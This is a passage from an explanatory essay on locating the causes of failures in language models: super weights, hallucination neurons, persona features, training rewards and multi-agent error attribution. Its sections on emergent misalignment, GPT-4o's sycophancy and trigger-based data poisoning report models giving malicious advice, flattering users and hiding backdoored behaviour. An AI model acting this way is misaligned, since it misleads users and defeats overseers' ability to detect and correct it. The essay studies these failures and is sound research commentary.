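| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → too large to compute | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.4 → too large to compute | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Perplexity became much worse in all five models. OLMo-7B still answered most of the science questions correctly, which Subramanian and colleagues attribute to its size. Another possible reason is that the replication removed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for this model. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the model only had to rate the right answer above three others.

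Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in five further models and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but this test can't show that, because Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for unusually large activations, and their control had shown that most of the largest weights hardly matter. In Llama 3.2 1B, one of the five models, Mao and colleagues' results suggest that a better candidate is among the output weights of neuron 1,417.

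Mixture-of-experts models provide better evidence of variation. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post for the company Ceramic, Wesel (2025) used large activations to find candidate weights in four such models, then set those weights to zero. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently. Its critical weights were in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had found to be essential. The other three models also had large activations, so they may contain critical weights that this search missed.

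Even models of similar size can differ greatly in how much they depend on a single channel. According to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing one channel from LLaDA-8B makes it repeat the same few tokens whatever the prompt, while removing the channel with the largest values from Llama 3.1 8B reduces its accuracy only slightly.

### What a super weight can explain

Removing a super weight has an enormous effect on a model, but this doesn't make the weight the source of the mistakes the intact model makes. If Llama-7B gives a wrong date, its super weight is in place and working, just as it is when the date is right.

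A super weight helps explain why a model can deteriorate after compression. Engineers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which saves memory, but a crude method can distort the largest weights. Yu and colleagues found that keeping the super weight exact made a simple rounding method work much better. An engineer should therefore check this weight first if a compressed model performs worse than the original.

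Acting alone, the weight has no addition effect, because one weight in an otherwise empty network produces no text. Any share of the model's fluency assigned to it would be arbitrary, since the fluency depends on the weight and the rest of the network together. Sensitivity is more informative. When Yu and colleagues increased the super weight instead of removing it, accuracy improved slightly at some settings. The model needs the weight but gains little from increasing it, much as twenty inches of ethylene absorbed little more heat than ten.

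Training critical weights may also be a poor way to repair a model. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights in OLMo-1B on science questions, and accuracy fell from 60.7 to 25.3 per cent. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised it to 64.2 per cent, in a single run. They call the 100 weights super weights, but Yu and colleagues list only two for this model, so the result mostly concerns large weights in general.

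### Neurons that predict false answers

Working models can *hallucinate*, which means stating something false as if it were true. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons associated with hallucination in six models with 4 to 70 billion weights. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from these measurements, with a penalty that made it ignore most neurons.

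The classifier kept between 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000. On new trivia questions, where guessing would be right half the time, it classified 70 to 84 per cent of answers correctly. Classifiers given the same number of random neurons scored 56 to 68 per cent. The chosen neurons were clearly better on these questions, but the random neurons also carried some of the signal, which suggests that the signal is widespread. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about things that do not exist, however, the classifier using the chosen neurons was right in only 43 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for random neurons.

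To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers, and to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The trend was uneven, and in the smallest model the tendency to give in to users first rose and then fell. These results are evidence that the neurons affect how readily a model goes along with its user, but they don't establish that the same neurons cause wrong answers to ordinary trivia questions. Trivia accuracy can't establish this either, because Gao and colleagues chose how many neurons to include partly by how well each model did on trivia with those neurons switched off.

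In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons of this kind, and in a medical version of the model. The classifier again predicted errors, using nine neurons to tell a wrong trivia answer from a right one in about 81 per cent of pairs. The researchers then altered the neurons and counted correct answers.

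| Model and questions | Unaltered | Chosen neurons off | Chosen neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Switching off the neurons lowered accuracy, though it should have raised it if they caused wrong answers. Cavus and colleagues regard the fall as confirming a causal effect because it is statistically significant, but their test only compares the altered model with the unaltered one. The important comparison is with switching off random neurons. In Gemma, that lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the chosen neurons. In MedGemma, it changed accuracy by twice as much as switching off the chosen neurons did, and in the opposite direction.

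Two features of the replication also make it hard to interpret. Cavus and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as an error, so a model that replaced false statements with "I don't know" would not have scored better. They also selected every neuron the classifier used, whereas Gao and colleagues selected only those whose activity pointed towards a wrong answer. The replication may therefore have switched off some neurons associated with right answers.

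The search doesn't identify a unique set of neurons. Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room and a classifier predicts whether the heating is on, with a penalty for each thermometer it uses. It will use only one, and slightly different readings might make it use the other. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons across three sets of questions, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the selection. When they repeated the search on resampled data, the selections overlapped only moderately, and no neuron appeared in the selections for all three sets of questions.

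Researchers have studied hallucination extensively and found many small parts of a network that predict it, but this evidence does not trace it to a small source. A better test would switch off whole groups of correlated neurons and count false answers, refusals and correct answers separately. For comparison, it would also need to switch off other groups of the same size whose neurons are equally correlated with one another.

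### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that teaching a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. They called this *emergent misalignment*. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in the company's model GPT-4o, and also produced it by training on 6,000 examples of bad advice on topics such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on the bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The researchers measured the failure by giving models 44 prompts and counting answers that showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

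To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the values in GPT-4o's middle layer. They chose the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, then added each one to the original GPT-4o. Ten stood out for producing malicious answers while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent. The strongest normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

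Ten features out of 2.1 million is 1 in 210,000, but this fraction isn't comparable with one weight in 7 billion, because each feature is a direction that involves many of the values in a layer, and the researchers choose how many features the autoencoder has. An autoencoder with half as many features might contain nearly the same direction, which would then be twice as large a fraction of the total.

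The addition effect is strong, and others have found it too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models with single features. The steering made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

Being able to switch a behaviour on doesn't show how it usually starts. But Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona feature had become more active in every misaligned model they examined, and that this increase perfectly separated those models from the others.

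They still had not shown that the feature is necessary, because pushing it in the opposite direction may have overridden a separate cause, as it might have with Llama's clarifying questions. A cleaner test would return the feature to its level before the bad training and leave the rest of the misaligned model unchanged.

The size of the increase also matters. When 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, but the model gave no malicious answers to the 44 prompts. Malicious answers may have become more likely but stayed too rare to appear, as with the log-odds in the dose curves above, or the feature may produce them only in combination with other changes.

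No single feature accounts for the whole failure. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase them. Different kinds of bad training produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, and Wang and colleagues could not match any of these mixtures to one feature. They therefore have good evidence that a small group of features contributes to the failure, but no estimate of how much each one contributes.

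### One direction in many models

Two related groups, led by Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, approached the problem with smaller models. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's group looked for the simplest training that would still produce the failure, down to a change of *rank one* in a single weight matrix W:

W + baᵀ

A rank-one update to a layer's weight matrix makes the layer add a fixed pattern b to its output, in proportion to how far the input extends along a direction a. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, the update requires 10,000 new numbers, compared with the 25 million already in the matrix. Such an experiment shows how small a change can cause the failure, but ordinary training changes many matrices at once and may cause it in another way.

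*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found nearly the same direction in the internal values of separately trained misaligned models. This is what one would expect if the training strengthens something the models already contain, but the direction could also be a common by-product of misbehaving, since researchers find it by examining models that already misbehave. To address this, the paper identifies a small set of persona directions before any harmful training, then compares the effects of altering them with those of altering an equal number of random directions. This is stronger evidence that the directions contribute to the failure, because the failure can't have created them.

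*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that the harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. The failure would then come from a general loss of structure rather than from a small part of the network. Some of Vetter and colleagues' results could fit either explanation, because the harmful training weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant and strengthened features for deception and manipulation.

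*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes an experiment that could help decide between these two explanations. Researchers would give a model the harmful training while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as the original model did when playing each of many characters. If the assistant still became malicious while the characters stayed distinct, the collapse would not be necessary for the failure, and a shift towards a harmful persona would be the better explanation. If the malice disappeared, the collapse account would gain support, although the extra training might also have prevented the shift directly.

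## Failures traced to a small part of the training or the surrounding system

Researchers who study emergent misalignment know which training caused it, because they supply the bad examples themselves. A developer who notices a failure in a finished model has to search back through training data, reward signals and instructions for the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search, prompted by a mostly harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in answers about other subjects.

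### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few mentions of goblins and asked the team to include them in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but OpenAI did not find the level of use especially alarming.

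The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. This setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response with the setting as without it.

OpenAI then examined its training reward signals, one of which encouraged the Nerdy style. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that lacked those words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but that percentage requires at least 21. If either kind of answer were equally likely to score higher in each dataset, the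 answers with those words would score higher in 16 or more of 21 independent datasets about once in 75 such audits. The percentage does not show how much higher the scores were.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the rest. It also found many creature words in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples. A rewarded habit can then appear in those examples and grow stronger in the next round, much as warming adds water vapour to the air, which causes more warming.

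### Observations and interventions

Most of this evidence comes from observation. OpenAI had not yet changed anything to see whether the goblins would disappear.

| Observation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the mentions came from the Nerdy setting | The playful instructions produced them, or Nerdy users asked more often about fantasy |
| The Nerdy reward gave creature answers higher scores | Those answers were also more playful in other ways |
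| Mentions rose together with and without the Nerdy instructions | Another part of the training raised both |

OpenAI could have tested the reward directly by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the same answer and scoring it again. Even without this test, its explanation is probably right, because the reward accounts for all three observations while each alternative accounts for only one.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This intervention removed only the instructions that elicited the behavior. The model's weights stayed the same, so whatever effect the reward had on them remained.

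That is why withdrawing the setting did not prevent the problem in GPT-5.5, which launched without the setting but mentioned goblins even more often. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained the creature words. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

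The Decoder also writes that the Nerdy setting "drove" 66.7 per cent of the mentions, but that figure is only the share that occurred in that setting. The share caused by the reward could be larger, because the reward may also have caused mentions outside the setting, or smaller, because the playful instructions might have produced some goblin mentions without any reward.

OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Its account doesn't give the rate of mentions for a model trained after these changes. Because OpenAI made both changes together, a drop in that rate would not show how much each contributed. OpenAI could test this by training four small models with the reward, the reused answers, both, or neither. If the reward started the habit and reuse enlarged it, the reward alone should produce some extra mentions, and the two together should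 produce more. Reused answers from a model that never received the reward should produce hardly any extra mentions.

### Several changes at once: sycophancy in GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious failure. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

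OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), gave one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback from users. On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

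One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 2 points below an honest one, and user ratings score it 1.5 points higher. The honest answer still wins by half a point. Now suppose another change halves the influence of the primary reward. The honest answer would win by 1 point without the user ratings, but the flattering answer wins by half a point with them, so the failure in this example requires both changes.

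This account is plausible, but the separate tests are weak evidence for it. OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy at the time, so a change could have increased sycophancy and still looked beneficial. Some expert testers had said the updated model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other tests and a trial with users had gone well.

Withdrawing the update does not show which part of it caused the failure either. Suppose the update contains three changes, and the old model gives sycophantic answers to 1 per cent of test prompts and the updated model to 80 per cent. At least three explanations would fit these results.

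| Changes included | One change is responsible | All three are necessary | Each adds 2 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One | 80% for the responsible change, 1% for the others | 1% | 7% |
| Two | 80% if they include the responsible change, otherwise 1% | 1% | 36% |
| All three | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Withdrawing all three changes at once compares only the top and bottom rows, which are the same for every explanation. To tell the explanations apart, OpenAI would have to train models with one or two of the changes and measure sycophancy in each. Three changes give eight combinations, and repeating each training run would show how much the results vary by chance. In the last column, each change contributes independently, but a developer who tested them separately might dismiss a rise from 1 to 7 per cent. Independent changes that look harmless alone can therefore produce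 a large failure together.

Ten changes would give 1,024 combinations. A developer could instead test each change alone and then the full update with each change left out, which takes 22 models, including the old model and the full update. As with components inside a network, these tests could still miss the cause of a failure that any two of the ten changes can produce.

### Poisoned documents: number or proportion?

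People can also cause failures deliberately. In a *poisoning* attack, someone adds documents to the training data to teach the model an unwanted behaviour. Often the behaviour appears only after a particular phrase, called a trigger, so ordinary tests do not reveal it.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many such documents are needed (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. Larger models received more ordinary text, about 20 tokens per weight. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They trained each of the 24 combinations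 three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger, and considered a rise above 50 a noticeable failure. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. The second share is about 22 times the first, but the effect was similar, so the number of documents predicts the effect much better than their proportion does. Similarly, absorption by Tyndall's vapours depends on how much vapour lies along the path, and adding nitrogen hardly changes it.

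"Near-constant" allows some variation, because the researchers tried only three numbers. The minimum lies between 100 and 250, so it could differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5, which is still small compared with the difference in the amount of training text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by ordinary text.

They found the same pattern in a smaller fine-tuning experiment. Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The models still behaved normally without the trigger, and nearly always did so when given a phrase similar to it.

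The experiments cover a narrow set of behaviours, and it is unclear whether more complicated ones would take more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether behaviour learned in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The results show that a tiny part of the training data can cause a failure, but not that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial model.

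### Tracing a behaviour back to its training data

Souly and colleagues knew which documents were responsible, whereas *data attribution* starts from a model's behaviour and tries to find the training examples that caused it. According to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), the standard definition of an example's effect is the change that results from retraining the model without it. Neither this effect nor a Shapley value is practical to calculate for billions of examples.

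*Influence functions* estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. For a training example z and a test question q,

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how changing each weight would change the loss on z, and ∇L(q) does the same for q. The matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current weights. The formula uses the inverse of H to estimate how the weights would move if z were removed from training. The influence divided by n, the number of training examples, is the predicted rise in the loss on q without z.

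Suppose training sets a model's only weight to the average of ten numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. If the loss for each number is half its squared distance from the weight, H is 1, and the method predicts that removing the 14 will lower the weight by (14 − 5)/10, or 0.9. The weight actually falls by 1, because the other nine numbers average 4. The estimate is close because one number is a small part of the data and the loss curve is simple.

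The formula is harder to apply to a language model. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. H is also far too large to invert, so researchers approximate it. Even the true effect of removing one example can be hard to measure, because two training runs on identical data can differ by chance.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions could pick out the training sentences from which a model had learned a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They separated out all the sentences that contained the pattern or fact, then trained one model with them and one without to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. In models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, the examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always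 contain the pattern or fact. The paper also cites an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

The training documents that taught a model a fact are harder to find when there are many of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. Each attribution method ranked the documents, and if N documents had taught a fact, the researchers counted how many of those were in the top N. One method, TRAK, found about 90 per cent of them when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10 per cent when each had 50. Another, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. A simple search for matching words did well throughout, because each invented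 fact used distinctive names.

Part of the problem is saturation, where the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. For a word predicted with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p. At p = 0.99, it is a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds, which researchers could measure instead. The words that taught the fact can therefore add almost nothing to the score once the model has learned it well. The usual methods also average over the whole document, which dilutes the effect of the few important words.

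Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a simple method that compares gradients found 1 per cent of the right documents. Counting only the top words raised this to 30 per cent, log-odds alone raised it to 35, and the two together raised it to 100. On a separate set of facts, they also retrained models to check the rankings, and log-odds improved all three methods they tested. The near-perfect scores come from invented facts, though, and ordinary training data is less tidy.

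A low influence score for a repeated document can be correct, because removing one of 50 documents that teach the same fact would hardly change the model's answers. To find all 50, a developer needs to estimate the effect of removing them together. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes that in language models, influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting examples. As with attribution patching, developers can use the estimates to find candidates, but then have to test them, here by retraining the model without those examples.

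OpenAI had an easier task with the goblins, because it could search for the word. Sycophantic examples have no such marker.

### Finding the decisive error among several agents

When several agents work on a task, a developer can look for the cause of a failure in the record of what each agent did. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table, which caused the team to answer five instead of six at step 19.

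Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 such systems. They call an error *decisive* if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If τ is the original run and τ′ is the run after correcting agent i at step t, the error is decisive when

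Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the records and labelling the failures. Before discussing the labels with each other, they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the agent and the step. Later researchers have done much better on the same 184 failures.

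| Study | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The two figures for 2025 come from different methods, and each is an average over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, withheld the answer, which makes the search harder. The table combines their results for the benchmark's two parts. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, supplied the answer. All three newer methods trace how information passed from one step to another, instead of judging each step separately.

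Failures are still difficult to trace in long records. In the LongRCA benchmark, where runs average 156 steps, the best method that Luo and colleagues tested found the exact step in only 23.6 per cent of cases.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, where Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3 per cent of a sample of 300 failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that its creators put one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This is an addition test, so the cause is known much more reliably than when experts infer it from a record. But inserting an error can leave other traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that, in one of the benchmark's systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on the labels scored almost 100 per cent on that system, but their scores fell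 by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

Deng and colleagues used general-purpose models without training them on the labels. Xu and Gao found that such models lost at most 9 points in the same test, so this clue probably does not explain the 80.3 per cent. Inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

Some disagreements with the labels may also be reasonable. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 failed runs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. A benchmark that accepts only one step will count some defensible answers as wrong.

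### A failure with two sufficient errors

The definition of a decisive error is problematic when two errors are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose one agent misreads a hotel price at step 3, another misreads a flight price at step 7, and a third adds the two prices without checking them. Either mistake alone would make the total wrong.

Zhang and colleagues write that after a correction, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". The result depends on what that means.

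| What happens to the later steps | Correct the hotel price | Correct the flight price | Decisive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay as recorded | Still fails | Still fails | None |
| The agents run again from that point | Succeeds if the flight error does not recur | Still fails | The hotel error, in some reruns |
| Someone corrects them all | Succeeds | Still fails | The hotel error |

The failure has two obvious mistakes but no decisive error if the later steps stay as recorded. If the agents run again instead, correcting a mistake has only some probability of preventing the failure. For example, if the flight error recurs in 60 per cent of reruns, only 40 per cent succeed after the hotel price is corrected.

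If someone also corrects all the later steps, the agent that misread the hotel price gets all the blame because it acted first. Under this reading, even a harmless spelling mistake at step 1 could be the earliest decisive error, because correcting it and everything after it also produces a success. The experts who labelled Who&When presumably didn't blame harmless mistakes like this, but the formal definition doesn't rule it out.

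*DCFA* (2026) amends the definition for failures that no single correction can repair, and selects the correction that reduces the failure most. This works if the failure can be more or less severe. If the hotel price is wrong by £200 and the flight price by £50, both in the same direction, correcting the hotel price brings the total closer to the right figure than correcting the flight price does. But if the task is only marked as passed or failed, neither correction alone changes the result, so the two errors tie. A Shapley value would also split the blame equally.

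*POIROT* (2026) allows a failure to be attributed to several components at once. It describes a system with seven components and represents each possible explanation as a set of them, which gives 128 sets. Here the right answer would be the set containing both agents. *VERSE* (2026) added faults to runs that had succeeded. Two faults together made 81.0 per cent of the runs fail, more than either fault did alone.

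A developer can look for such sets by correcting errors in pairs and rerunning the later steps several times. A run of 156 steps has 12,090 pairs of steps, so the developer would first need a short list of suspected errors. Correcting all of them at once would show whether the list includes enough of the errors to repair the run. Putting each error back on its own would then show which ones can cause the failure without the others.

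## Where a neural network differs from a mixture of gases

Tyndall preferred gases to solids and liquids for studying how matter absorbs heat. In solids and liquids, Tyndall wrote in 1861, the particles "mutually control and limit each other", which adds something to what each would do separately. The molecules of a gas are "perfectly free", so he could attribute the absorption to them individually. Their freedom helped him in four ways:

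- Nature supplies the units. Two chemists who analyse the same air will both find molecules of water, nitrogen and carbon dioxide.
- A chemist can separate the units, by drying the air or collecting one gas in its own bottle.
- A molecule acts in the same way in every sample.
- The other molecules do not adapt when someone removes one kind. Nitrogen absorbs no more heat in dry air than in damp air.

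Real gases fit this description closely but not perfectly. Colliding molecules broaden one another's absorption lines, so water vapour absorbs somewhat more heat when nitrogen surrounds it. The separate components were not always obvious either. The oxygen Tyndall made by passing a current through water absorbed 4 units of heat with its ozone left in and 1 unit after he removed the ozone. Both gases contain only oxygen atoms, with three per molecule in ozone and two in ordinary oxygen.

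In some respects a network is easier to experiment on than a gas. A researcher can copy it exactly, run it twice on the same prompt and set any neuron to any value, while Tyndall had to worry about leaks, damp and impure samples. Deciding which units to alter is harder than altering them, and none of Tyndall's four advantages fully applies to a network.

### More features than neurons

A model's internal lists have a few thousand positions, but the text it processes has far more properties. Li and Subramani note that earlier researchers had observed that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. This is called *superposition*. In one small model, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features that responded to things such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

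Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose a network has to represent three features, A, B and C, and gives each a direction 120 degrees from the others:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers measure a feature by how far the neurons' values extend along its direction, and treat a negative result as zero.

| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
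|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers the values of all three correctly. When two are active, it identifies the right pair but at half strength. It cannot distinguish all three being active from none being active. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together, as with DNA sequences and Hebrew text.

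Suppose B is active and a researcher sets neuron 2 to zero. The reading for B falls from 1 to 0.25, and the reading for C rises from below zero to 0.25, so later layers can no longer distinguish B from C. The researcher has not removed any one feature. Knowing the right directions helps only partly, because projecting out direction A removes A completely but also reduces the reading for B from 1 to 0.75. By contrast, a chemist can remove all the carbon dioxide from a bottle of air without losing a quarter of the water vapour, even though the two gases absorb some of the same wavelengths.

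Directions in large models can overlap much less. In a list of 8,192 numbers, two random directions of length one typically overlap by about 0.011, compared with 0.5 in the example, so removing one hardly affects the other. But small overlaps can add up. If 100 other features are active at full strength in random directions, they typically disturb the reading of any one feature by about 0.11.

### Four inventories of one network

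Because nature doesn't supply the units, researchers choose them, and each choice produces a different list of parts.

| Unit | How many there are | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole blocks of neurons | 234 to 1,188 in the models Li and Subramani studied | Much the same parts matter in every example of a task | Many tasks share them |
| Single neurons | 229,376 to 350,208 in the same models | More specific to one task | Different neurons matter in different examples |
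| Directions | Unlimited | One direction can capture a property spread over many neurons | The researcher usually has to decide in advance which property to look for |
| Learned features | As many as the researcher chooses | The researcher need not name the properties in advance | They reproduce the network only approximately |

Li and Subramani measured the trade-off between the first two rows. For each example of a task, they selected the tenth of the parts with the highest estimated importance, then calculated what share of those parts were selected for at least half of the task's examples. For heads and blocks, the median share was 89 per cent with one method of estimating importance and 78 per cent with another. For neurons, it was about 4 per cent with either method.

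But the neurons that did recur were far more specific to their task. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did, whereas with heads and blocks the choice of task made little difference. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tried learned features, the features behaved much like neurons and did not combine the two advantages.

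The search method also affects the list. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two selections as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. For heads and blocks, two methods applied to the same task gave an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. A list of the heads behind a failure may therefore depend more on the search method than on the failure.

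Many researchers turned to learned features because they believed single neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the output of a block of neurons, after its last matrix had mixed the neurons' values. Measuring each neuron before the mixing made the sets of important parts about 100 times smaller. When they also used a better way of estimating importance, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb in sentences such as "The parents are".

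Arora and colleagues also list the weaknesses of learned features. In *splitting*, one feature becomes several when a larger set of features is learned. In *absorption*, a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases. For example, a feature for animals might stay inactive on "dog" because a separate dog feature activates instead. A researcher who removed the animal feature would wrongly conclude that the model can discuss dogs without representing them as animals. Neurons don't have these problems because they are part of the network itself, but superposition can still make one neuron serve several purposes.

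### Parts that change their role

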